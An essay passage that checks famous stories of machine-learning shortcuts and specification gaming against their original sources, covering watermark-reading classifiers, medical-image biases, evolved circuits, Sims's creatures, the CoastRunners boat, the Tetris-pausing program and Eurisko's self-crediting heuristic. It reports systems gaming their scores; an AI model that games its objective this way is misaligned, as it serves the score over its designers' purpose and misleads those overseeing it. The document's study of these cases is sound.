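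Across the 20 classes, the deep network had an average precision of 72.12, against 55.99 for the older Fisher vector classifier. Average precision is a score out of 100 for how well a model ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones. On horses the two were almost equal, at 81.60 and 80.45. The researchers then mapped how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's score. The deep network relied on pixels on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier relied almost entirely on the bottom left corner, where some of the photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's map changed completely and the deep network's hardly changed.

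In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found the tag in about one fifth of the horse pictures. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". They then sorted the classifier's behaviour on horse pictures into four groups. Two depended on the tag, one on the horse and its rider, and one on hurdles and other signs of horse riding. The classifier therefore had several ways of recognising a horse picture, whereas a short retelling would suggest that it only detected watermarks.

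People who tell the story about a neural network blame the wrong model, but the deep network had a fault of its own. The 2019 analysis showed that it recognised some aeroplanes by padding, the filler that the researchers' own software added around each picture to make it square. Around aeroplanes the filler was mostly plain blue, and changing how the software made it strongly affected the network's answers. The researchers had missed this when they checked the maps for all 20 classes by eye. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports that the network may have relied on backgrounds of sky, which is close but places the fault in the photographs instead of the software. The difference matters because the researchers could have fixed the padding without taking new pictures.

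### The rulers in the skin cancer pictures

In 2017 Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues at Stanford University published *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, and retrained it on 129,450 clinical pictures covering more than 2,000 skin diseases. On pictures with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, the network did about as well as 21 dermatologists at telling common skin cancers from harmless growths and melanomas from ordinary moles. The paper doesn't mention any problem with rulers.

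The rulers came up later, in a press interview with Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team. Doctors usually measure a growth only if it worries them, so pictures with a ruler more often showed cancer, and the network was more likely to call a growth malignant when it saw one. The passage that people quote is mostly the journalist's paraphrase, but Novoa and some of his co-workers then made the same point in a letter to a dermatology journal, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018). The ruler effect is therefore a first-hand report by the people who built the system, which is good evidence that they saw something.

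Nobody seems to have published how large the effect was. To find out, the team could have counted the pictures with rulers, cropped the rulers out and run the network again. Without that test, it is impossible to know whether the comparison with the 21 dermatologists owed anything to rulers. Shortened versions go much further. One reader whom *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes summed the case up as predicting tumours by looking for the ruler, as though the network had learned nothing about skin. (The essay itself dates the Stanford paper to 2011, six years too early.)

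Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) measured a similar effect in another system in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They tested a commercial network on 130 moles and melanomas, with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark the skin. Without ink, the network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles. With ink around the same moles, it flagged 58. It also caught all 23 melanomas instead of 22, because the ink raised its estimate of danger for moles and melanomas alike.

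*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* contains a reasonable objection to counting either case as a failure. If doctors mark and measure the growths that worry them, ink and rulers carry real information, and a network that uses them might do better in a clinic than one that doesn't. Only a field trial could settle this. But a doctor who consults a network wants a second opinion, and a network that responds to the doctor's own ruler is partly repeating the doctor's opinion. A photograph that a patient took at home would also lack the ink or ruler, so the network could give false reassurance.

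### Pneumonia and asthma

In the usual version of the asthma story, a neural network would have sent pneumonia patients with asthma home. The story comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh, and the most widely cited account is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had trained the project's neural network. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others more cheaply at home.

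One of the other methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for rules such as "if the patient has these features, predict this outcome". It produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule was true of the data, though it looked absurd because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Hospitals had admitted these patients, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

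Some invented numbers show the danger. Suppose 20 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, but only 5 percent die in intensive care, and 11 percent of all other patients die. The records show only the 5 percent rate, so a model trained on them rates asthma patients as safer than average. That forecast is correct as long as hospitals keep treating these patients in intensive care. If a hospital uses it to send them home, they lose the treatment that kept their death rate low, and the rate rises to 20 percent.

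The researchers never saw the neural network make this mistake, because they had no good way of looking inside it. They inferred that it must have found the pattern if the cruder rule learner had. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the network had "certainly" learned it, but two years later, in the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana was only "pretty sure". The explanation was also less firm in the 2017 account, where the project's doctors said that the rule was probably a true pattern. They supposed that asthma patients got intensive treatment and also sought help sooner because they paid attention to their breathing. Nobody in either account checked this against records of who went to intensive care.

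The inference about the network is still likely to be right. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. In 2015 Caruana and his colleagues trained a new, readable kind of model on the records of 14,199 patients from the original study, with the same division into training and test cases, and it showed the same pattern. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, possibly for the same reason. (In the 2017 talk the pair had become chest pain and heart disease, so even a first-hand witness can drift.)

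Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) described the project's rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The two sample rules they printed concern age, blood oxygen and blood pressure, and asthma appears only in their list of possible inputs. But they did warn that any model built on their data, which covered only hospital patients, assumed that low-risk patients would do no worse at home. They planned to test this assumption on data that included people treated outside hospital.

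Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the same patients. Among the patients each model predicted would survive, the share who had died differed by no more than one percentage point between models. Choosing a readable model over a black box therefore sacrificed less accuracy than the story implies, at least on this dataset. On another dataset, the neural network was clearly better, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who lived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

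The rule learner was not very readable either. The versions that Cooper and colleagues tested contained 204 rules on average, and someone still had to notice the one about asthma.

No hospital sent anyone home on the network's advice. The group judged the network too risky for a clinical trial and went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, in which they could correct the weight for asthma by hand. They knew how to repair the network for asthma, but their main worry was that it might have learned a similar pattern for another group, such as pregnant women, without anyone noticing. Doctors did get a tool from this line of work. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) sorted patients into five classes, using data on 14,199 hospital patients. The Pittsburgh project had exactly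 the same number of patients, and Michael Fine also worked on it, so the data are almost certainly the same.

Caruana did not consider the asthma pattern an error in the data. He pointed out that an insurer forecasting deaths would be right to use it. The mistake was using a prediction of deaths under normal hospital care to decide who could safely go without that care. More records from the same hospitals would not have helped, so the case looks more like a wrongly chosen objective than like the tank story.

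### How serious is dataset bias?

Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, thinks that dataset bias is real but that the tank story exaggerates it. He also points out that people routinely apply image networks in new settings with considerable success, and he cites studies in which classifiers lost only a little accuracy on new data and the most accurate ones usually remained the most accurate.

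One of those studies, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), tested ImageNet models on newly collected pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far less than the tank network's drop to chance, and the ranking of the models barely changed. But the researchers had copied the original method of collecting pictures as closely as they could, so the new pictures probably shared many of the old biases. This made the test mild compared with moving a classifier to a different hospital.

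Branwen's list of real cases includes a remark by Dan Piponi, who said that a network at his work had used annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital, which was informative because hospitals specialise in different injuries. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured this kind of effect using about 158,000 X-rays from three American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2 percent of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Predicting pneumonia solely from which of these two institutions an X-ray came from would have given an AUC of 0.861.

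Their networks could tell the two sources apart in more than 99.9 percent of cases. A network trained on X-rays from both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the sources caused this drop, the researchers built training sets in which the rates were equal. The network then did about as well on the Indiana X-rays as on its own held-out X-rays. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source, the held-out score rose but the score on the Indiana X-rays did not.

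Some of the results support Branwen's view. Networks trained at only one of the two institutions did as well in Indiana as on their own held-out X-rays. Performance was significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons. An AUC of 0.815 is also far from useless, though a hospital that had bought the system expecting 0.931 would have reason to object.

Treatment can leave a mark on X-rays, as it did in the pneumonia records. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested a network that looked for collapsed lungs. Its overall AUC was 0.87, but it scored 0.94 for patients who already had a drain and only 0.77 for those who didn't, who are the people who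 need the diagnosis.

Larger drops have occurred when the images of sick and healthy patients came from different collections. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many researchers combined X-rays of Covid patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data and got an AUC above 0.99 on held-out X-rays, but below 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals. This closely resembles the tank story, with one source for each answer and a nearly perfect test score, except that the networks stayed well above chance on the images from other hospitals.

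Newer methods still have this problem, at least on old benchmarks. One example is the radar research on military vehicles described earlier, which a 2026 review collected. Accuracy fell steeply without the background, but this may overstate how much the classifier relied on it, because the classifier was not trained on pictures with the background cut out. The better evidence is that a network given only the background still did far better than guessing.

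Branwen is probably right that total failure is rare, particularly for large pretrained networks, but he sets a very high bar by asking for deployed systems that bias has made "entirely useless". Losses of 0.1 to 0.3 in AUC are common enough in the medical studies to matter, and a system with such a loss would still give plausible answers. His argument that bias is largely self-limiting also works badly in medicine. If an asthma patient died after being sent home on a model's advice, the hospital would have to learn of the death, connect it with the advice and add the case to the training data before the model could be corrected. If the hospital kept records only of the patients it admitted, as in the Pittsburgh data, the mistake would never appear in them.

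## Evolved circuits and simulated creatures in the original papers and in retellings

Caruana's team had to infer what its neural network had learned about asthma because it had no good way to inspect the network. Similarly, engineers who evolve circuits can test whether a circuit works but often have to guess why, and people who retell the work tend to present the guess as fact.

Artificial evolution searches for a design by trial and error. The researcher encodes each design as a string of symbols, such as the settings of a chip's switches, and usually starts with a population of random strings. A program builds or simulates each design and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then copies the best designs with a few random changes, often combines parts of two good ones, and scores the results. Over hundreds or thousands of rounds, called generations, the scores tend to rise. Nobody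 has to understand the designs for this to work, and a design that scores well for the wrong reason will survive too.

### Thompson's tone detector

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) described the first circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used a chip with a 64 by 64 grid of small logic cells, whose functions and connections a computer can set. He gave the evolutionary program a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other.

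The task was hard because the circuit had no clock and no external timing parts. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, but even the faster tone takes about 100,000 nanoseconds to complete a cycle. Many people thought 100 cells were too few to overcome this difference in timescale.

Each generation had 50 designs. The program loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the difference between its average outputs for the two frequencies. Thompson calibrated the score so that a circuit that simply passed its input to its output would earn nothing. Without this correction, small measurement effects raised the scores of such circuits enough to trap the search. After about 3,500 generations the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations took two to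 three weeks.

Thompson then worked out which cells mattered. Only about half of the cells and wires had any connected path to the output. He also ran a program that fixed each cell in turn at a constant value and left it fixed if the score did not fall. By his count, this left a working core of 32 cells.

The core included a few cells with no connected path by which they could affect the output. Holding most of these cells constant only added some unwanted pulses or a short delay. Holding one of them constant damaged the circuit badly, although its output was not used. Two active connections between other cells ran through that cell, so it was not completely isolated.

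Thompson measured these effects but only suggested a cause. He wrote that the influence "probably" came from a very local interaction between neighbouring components, and named the power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as possible routes. He did no experiment to decide between them. Later in the paper he was less cautious, writing that the circuit had been "shown" to use subtle interactions between adjacent components.

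Thompson also tested how temperature affected the circuit. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it was exposed to during evolution, around a chip temperature of 31.2 °C. He then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time.

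When Thompson moved the final population to a different corner of the same chip, the best design lost about 7 percent of its score. Another design was within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson asked whether the design would fail on another chip of the same type, but in this paper he tested only a new region of the original chip. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that designs would have to tolerate the differences.

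### The oscillator that picked up radio signals

Paul Layzell, another Sussex researcher, built a board on which a computer could connect components in almost any arrangement through programmable switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes his attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, from ten transistors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, a part that stores charge, but Layzell wanted to do without one.

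Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation gave the search nowhere to start. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output signal even if it was just noise. Above 60 Hz, the score was:

fitness = a + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target − |target − f|)

Here *a* is the strength of the signal, *k* is a constant, and *f* is the average frequency over 20 samples taken in about 2 milliseconds. With frequencies in kHz, a signal steady at 25 scores 25*k* on top of its strength. One that varies between 20 and 30 but averages 25 scores only two thirds of that. The formula does not depend on whether the circuit generates the signal or receives it from elsewhere.

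Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals with rapidly changing frequencies. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were steady enough to pass a 2-millisecond test, and the copper tracks on the board would have served as an aerial.

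The researchers' main test was to bring a hand close to the board. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed. This shows that the circuits had extremely sensitive inputs, which a radio of this kind would need, but it doesn't identify the source of the signal. Bird and Layzell report no test with the computers switched off. They state in the abstract that some circuits had amplified radio signals, but in the body of the paper they wrote only "It seems that some circuits had amplified radio signals". Their explanation is probably right, since it accounts for both the weak signals and the sensitive inputs, but the evidence is indirect.

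Bird and Layzell had better evidence that some of Layzell's earlier circuits depended on the oscilloscope he was using to measure them. Those circuits stopped working when he unplugged it. He suspected that they were using it as a path for current to reach zero volts, so he simulated the circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and it worked.

In a third case, some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. This suggested that they needed the iron, but after the computer reloaded the design, it worked whether the iron was on or off. It failed only if the computer set the switches in a different order, so the circuit seems to have depended on some starting condition, such as leftover charge.

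### How two circuits become one

The two Sussex experiments are easy to confuse. Both evolved circuits on real hardware, and the circuits relied on physical effects their makers had not planned. Bird and Layzell's paper also describes Thompson's chip shortly before it describes the radio.

| | Thompson | Bird and Layzell |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 100 cells of a logic chip | Ten transistors and programmable switches |
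| Aim | Tell two tones apart | Oscillate at 25 kHz |
| Result | It worked | Half the runs worked, and some others amplified outside signals |
| Unplanned effect | Cells with no connected path to the output mattered | Board tracks probably acted as an aerial |
| Evidence | Holding cells constant lowered performance | Oscilloscope traces and the effect of a hand |
| Unsettled | How those cells influenced the others | Whether the signals came from the computers |

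A commenter on an internet forum told Thompson's story as if the chip had become a radio. When challenged for a source, the commenter looked it up and reported that "it wasn't a radio, but a voice-recognition circuit". The commenter no longer confused the chip with the radio but now said it recognized speech, while Thompson's 1997 paper describes only tones.

The spoken words probably come from a 1997 magazine article by the journalist Clive Davidson. The copy posted online as Davidson (2007) opens with a researcher shouting "Go!" and "Stop!" at a circuit whose output rises and falls accordingly. Thompson may have built such a circuit as a later step, in which case the retellings also merge two of his experiments.

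The commenter quotes a web essay that cites Davidson and changes other details. In the essay, the final circuit has 37 logic gates, five of them not connected to the rest "in any way", and stops working if those five lose power. The circuit in the paper has 32 cells, so the essay's figure may count the five twice. Thompson held each cell's output constant rather than cutting its power, and only one of the unconnected cells caused serious damage when he did this. Other cells' signals ran through that cell, so it was not wholly unconnected. The essay also presents an electromagnetic effect as the likely explanation, but this was only one of two that Thompson suggested.

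Davidson wrote that Thompson did not know how his circuit worked. This was a fair summary in 1997 but became less so after Thompson and Layzell published an analysis in 1999 that partly explained it. According to Bird and Layzell's summary of that analysis, the timing relied on an analogue property, "possibly parasitic capacitance", that changed the delays inside the circuit depending on the input frequency. Parasitic capacitance is the unintended storage of small amounts of charge in wires and components.

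Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey drew a larger conclusion from the mystery. In a feature in Discover, he suggested that nobody could analyse how evolved robots work, and that this would make people more inclined to regard them as conscious. According to the article, Thompson "isn't buying this".

Retellings also dramatized the evolved radio. Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, wrote that a circuit had "stunned engineers by turning itself into a radio receiver". A blog copy of the same article, *radio emerges from electronic soup* (2008), has a more careful sentence further down, in which the circuit behaves "more like a radio receiver". A reader who remembers only the opening would not know that half the runs had produced the oscillators Layzell wanted.

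Other retellings are accurate. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) mentions the researchers' admission that even the properly working oscillators were hard to explain. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) correctly gives the frequencies for Thompson's chip and the puzzling finding that parts that looked unnecessary turned out to be essential.

### Sims's falling creatures

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the control systems of simulated animals made of blocks. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) shows them swimming, walking, jumping and competing for a green cube. In the first of his two papers on the work that year, he wrote that land creatures could reach high speeds "by simply falling over", and that a researcher may have to prevent this.

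If a creature's score is its average speed over ten seconds, a rigid tower 20 metres tall would score 1 metre per second just by toppling, because its centre would move 10 metres sideways. A tower twice as tall would score twice as much. Sims prevented this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, so a tower would already be lying down when scoring began.

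Taken alone, that passage describes a precaution, because Sims did not write that any creature had fallen over to win. But Lehman and colleagues reported in a 2018 collection that this did happen. Sims's first attempts at evolving locomotion produced tall, rigid creatures that toppled over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving. The account appeared 24 years after the work, but Sims is one of its co-authors and it comes with a video. After Sims's work, Peter Krcah had a similar result in a different simulator. When he scored jumping by the height of a creature's centre of gravity, some creatures were tall towers that did not move.

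People who describe the walking creatures as a discovery are right, though they need the later source to prove it. The case of the cube is different. Sims explained in his second paper that each creature started behind a sloping plane, so taller ones had to start further back. He wrote that this helped to prevent the "inelegant strategy of simply falling over onto the cube".

In *The Power of Simulation*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who also retold the tank story, presented this as something that happened. She wrote that creatures grew exceptionally tall and "controlled the cube by simply falling over on it" before their opponents arrived. The page she cites describes Sims's precaution but doesn't show that any creatures did this. It may have happened, given what the walking creatures did, and Hayles may have had other information. She also credits Sims with a formula that compensated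 for height, but the sloping plane did this by its shape. Another forum commenter, relying on memory, had the tall creatures falling "towards the target", which confuses the cube contest with the walking trials, which had no target.

Hayles described the creatures in the video as "yearning" for the light, and reported that audiences always gave them motives, even people who knew they were watching a computer program. A creature that falls on the cube to beat its rival makes a better story than a sloping plane that stops it from doing so.

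Sims also warned that bugs that let energy leak into the simulated physics, and even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He called this a "lazy and often amusing" way to find bugs. He seems to have been writing from experience, and the 2018 account confirms this with two cases. Some swimmers reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Some jumpers knocked the corners of two of their own parts together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air.

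Lehman and colleagues trace the swimmers' trick to the Euler method, a simple way of calculating motion in small time steps. It treats speed and force as constant during each step, which adds energy that should not exist. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (hω)², where *h* is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If hω is 0.1, the energy grows by 1 percent per step, but if the weight bounces five times as fast, it grows by 25 percent, which is why fast twitching could work so well. Sims's 1994 paper describes a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step, so the paper probably describes the simulator after he had repaired it.

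Hayles also retells the physics bug, with creatures that developed paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them. Her version resembles the jumpers, but the passage she quotes from Sims mentions only energy leaks and round-off errors. Sims also mentions a set of "Virtual Creature Bloopers", with outtakes of unexpected cheating, and the paddles may come from there.

*The creative evolution of digital organisms* (2019), a blog post based on the 2018 collection, makes a different mistake, describing the somersaulting walkers as exploiting a bug in the physics engine. The physics of the fall was correct, since real towers fall over too. The fault was in the score, which rewarded speed from any source. Better physics would have stopped the twitching swimmers but not the falling towers.

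### Hillis's recollection

Sims ran his creatures on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer made by a company that Daniel Hillis had co-founded. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in October 2016, Hillis recalled evolving programs that sorted numbers far more efficiently than any he could write. He could read every line of them but could not explain why they worked.

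Hillis's interview is a first-hand account by an expert, although he gave it long after the work and without code or figures. It supports the claim that evolved programs can be hard to understand, but his programs did what he wanted, so they are not a case of specification gaming. He did not mention a round-off bug in the interview, so a story about one attributed to him needs another source. Even with that source, the story would rest on one person's memory, and it would add to the evidence about Sims's creatures only if Hillis had seen them exploit the bug himself.

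## Game-playing and program-writing systems in the original reports and in retellings

Sims had to invent a score for his creatures. Researchers who train programs on existing games can usually use the game's own score. But game designers write scoring rules for people, who know without being told that the point of a race is to finish it.

### The CoastRunners boat

The original report of the CoastRunners story is OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had included the boat-racing game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. But the game gave points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared.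 It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the course has 30 targets worth 100 points each and a race takes two minutes. A boat that hits every target scores 3,000 points. A boat that circles the lagoon every ten seconds, hitting three targets each time, completes 12 circles in those two minutes and scores 3,600. If each circle took 15 seconds, it would score only 2,400, less than the boat that raced. So the loophole depends on where the designers put the targets and how quickly the targets reappear.

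Clark and Amodei reported the behaviour first-hand, and their post includes a clip of it. But they did not give the learning algorithm, the length of training, the scores or the number of training runs that ended in the lagoon. They also did not say who the human players were or what they were trying to do. People racing for the finish would probably collect fewer points than a boat that ignored it, so the 20 percent doesn't show that the agent was better than people at collecting points. Clark and Amodei suggested remedies, such as having the agent imitate human racers or having people rate its runs, but reported no tests of them.

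Retellings usually keep the main point and change the details. In a 2020 DeepMind article, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's boat-racing agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting green blocks, meaning an extra reward that designers add to guide a learner towards the real goal. Clark and Amodei mention no such addition, since their agent was maximising the game's own score. The difference affects the remedy. Designers who add a shaping reward can reward progress and subtract the same amount for going back, so that a boat that completes a circle gains nothing. OpenAI would have had to replace or supplement the game's score.

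In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) writes that the boat collected "powerups" and cites DeepMind's article instead of OpenAI's post. A powerup normally makes a player stronger, so readers could think the boat was preparing to race. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), written for teaching, calls CoastRunners an Atari game, which Clark and Amodei did not. The mistake is easy to make because researchers often test reinforcement learning on old Atari games.

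James Meigs, a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, added that the boat bounced off bulkheads. He also wrote that a player could win without crossing the finish line, while Clark and Amodei wrote only that a player could get a high score without finishing. The second change distorts the story more, because the story depends on the difference between winning and scoring.

The strangest version is in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, where one description calls CoastRunners a plane-racing game in which the AI "flew circles around an island" before proceeding. The entry lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the party harmed, and classifies the timing as "Post-deployment". Clark and Amodei, however, described a training experiment and called the behaviour harmless in a video game. Anyone using the database to count failures of AI systems in public use would wrongly include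 this one.

### The Tetris pause

The story of the program that paused Tetris comes from Tom Murphy's 2013 paper *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*. He published it on April Fools' Day in the proceedings of SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but assured readers that "This work is 100% real" and put the source code and videos online.

Murphy wanted to automate games for the Nintendo Entertainment System without writing an objective for each one. The console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, which hold values such as the player's position, score and level. He recorded himself briefly playing a game, and his first program searched the recording for lists of bytes whose values tended to rise as he played.

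The program compared these lists as people compare dates, where a later year counts for more than an earlier month. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, finishing level 4 of world 1 takes the player to level 1 of world 2. The level number falls, but the pair counts as higher because the world number rises. The program generated many such lists and gave more weight to those that rose most between the start and end of the recording. Murphy's system treated increases in these lists as "winning."

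A second program searched for button presses that raised the numbers. It ran the game in an emulator, which imitates the console and can return to any saved moment. At each step it tried about 40 short sequences of presses, each lasting a sixth of a second, and followed each one with 40 continuations of up to about 13 seconds. It kept the most promising short sequence and repeated the process.

Murphy's program played *Super Mario Bros.* well and Tetris badly. Tetris gives a few points for placing a piece, so the program placed pieces quickly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. It could pause because Murphy had pressed the same button to get through the opening menus.

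In his discussion of another game, *Bubble Bobble*, Murphy explained why the program pauses. Some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising during a pause, so the program counts a paused game as modest progress. In *Bubble Bobble* it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until it found a good continuation, then resumed and killed three monsters. The same explanation probably applies to Tetris, except that the program never found a good continuation there.

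Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* changed two details. It reported that Murphy used high scores to teach the program, and that the program paused "to prevent itself from ever losing". The score may well have been among the rising numbers in the program's objective, but Murphy did not choose it as the goal. He also gave the program no instruction to avoid losing, and the same system sometimes lost a life by choice. At the start of world 1-3 in *Super Mario Bros.*, it made Mario jump straight into a pit. Murphy thought this was the best option it had found, because Mario restarted only one screen back and the objective did not include his remaining lives.

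Murphy's program inferred its goal from a recording, and that goal included counters that have nothing to do with playing well. The usual summary, that an AI was told not to lose, misplaces the fault by suggesting that someone gave a sensible order and the machine took it literally.

In a forum thread called *NES-game playing AI*, one reader attributed the program's bad stacking in Tetris to the points it got for each piece and to a search too short to find the larger reward for completing lines. Another replied that the program would still have paused the game if it had learned to complete lines. That seems right, because even a good game of Tetris usually ends, and shortly before the end every move would lead to a loss.

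Murphy's abstract for a conference talk gives a short, accurate summary, describing one program that watches a person play and works out what counts as winning, and another that searches for the button presses that win the most.

### Eurisko and its inventor

Eurisko was a program for discovering heuristics, or rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Its inventor, Douglas Lenat, explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that it kept a record with labelled slots for every concept it used. One slot held the concept's worth, from 0 to 1,000. Another named the concept's creator, which could be a person or one of the program's own heuristics.

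Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that Lenat once noticed the worth of a new heuristic rising steadily. The heuristic did nothing useful. It looked for the new concepts with the highest worth and put its own name in their creator slots. If Eurisko rewarded heuristics for the concepts credited to them, this would have raised the heuristic's worth without any discovery, which is a clear case of specification gaming.

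Lenat's description of the slots makes the story technically plausible. But George Johnson, a journalist who had interviewed Lenat, gave no date for the run and did not print the heuristic. He wrote that it had in effect "learned how to cheat", which makes the process sound more deliberate than it probably was. Eurisko produced many variants of its rules, and a variant that raised its own worth would survive longer than the others, even without any understanding.

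The other famous story concerns Traveller, a science fiction game in which players design fleets of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered fleets designed with Eurisko in the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982 and won both. Most entrants in 1981 had about 20 large ships, each with an enormous gun. Lenat's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with small weapons. In a typical battle, he lost about 15 ships in the first round and his opponent lost five, which left 81 against 15. After three more rounds, he had 46 and his opponent had one.

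Eurisko also found gaps in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat called such findings "unrealistic loopholes" and doubted that they had much application to real ships. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whose purpose matters, because the loopholes defeated the purpose of the game's designers but served Lenat's, which was to win.

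Lenat divided the credit for the victory "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, but he and his colleagues had entered 146 concepts about the game by hand, and he had supplied a reasonable starting fleet. About every 12 hours of machine time, he also removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked, which comes to roughly a hundred rounds of human selection in 1,300 hours of computing.

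Retellings tend to leave out this work. In *eurisko lives*, a thread on a forum for Traveller players, Lenat enters the rules and the system "somehow" generates optimal fleets. Nobody showed that the fleets were optimal. Lenat also mentioned that a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981, so it is doubtful that only a machine could have thought of such a fleet.

A version of the LessWrong wiki calls Eurisko "one of the first recursively self-improving systems". This has some basis, since Eurisko applied its heuristics to other heuristics and kept some of the results. But Lenat had also hoped it would usefully rewrite its own control code, and he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". After about 500 hours on mathematics, it had found 11 valuable new heuristics, none of them both powerful and specific to the subject.

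The story of Lenat's retirement from the tournament has also changed. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers would discontinue the tournaments if his team entered and won again in 1983. In the LessWrong wiki's version, they threatened to cancel if he entered at all. Lenat's 1983 paper mentions no threat and looks forward to that year's contest, so the threat may have come later. Johnson quotes no organiser, so the evidence for the threat is Lenat's own account.

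Critics complained that outsiders could not check Lenat's larger claims. White_Flame, a programmer interested in the history of these systems, writes of "grand claims but few eyewitnesses" in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. White_Flame adds that Lenat guarded Eurisko's code, avoided technical details in his papers and later said he had kept no copy.

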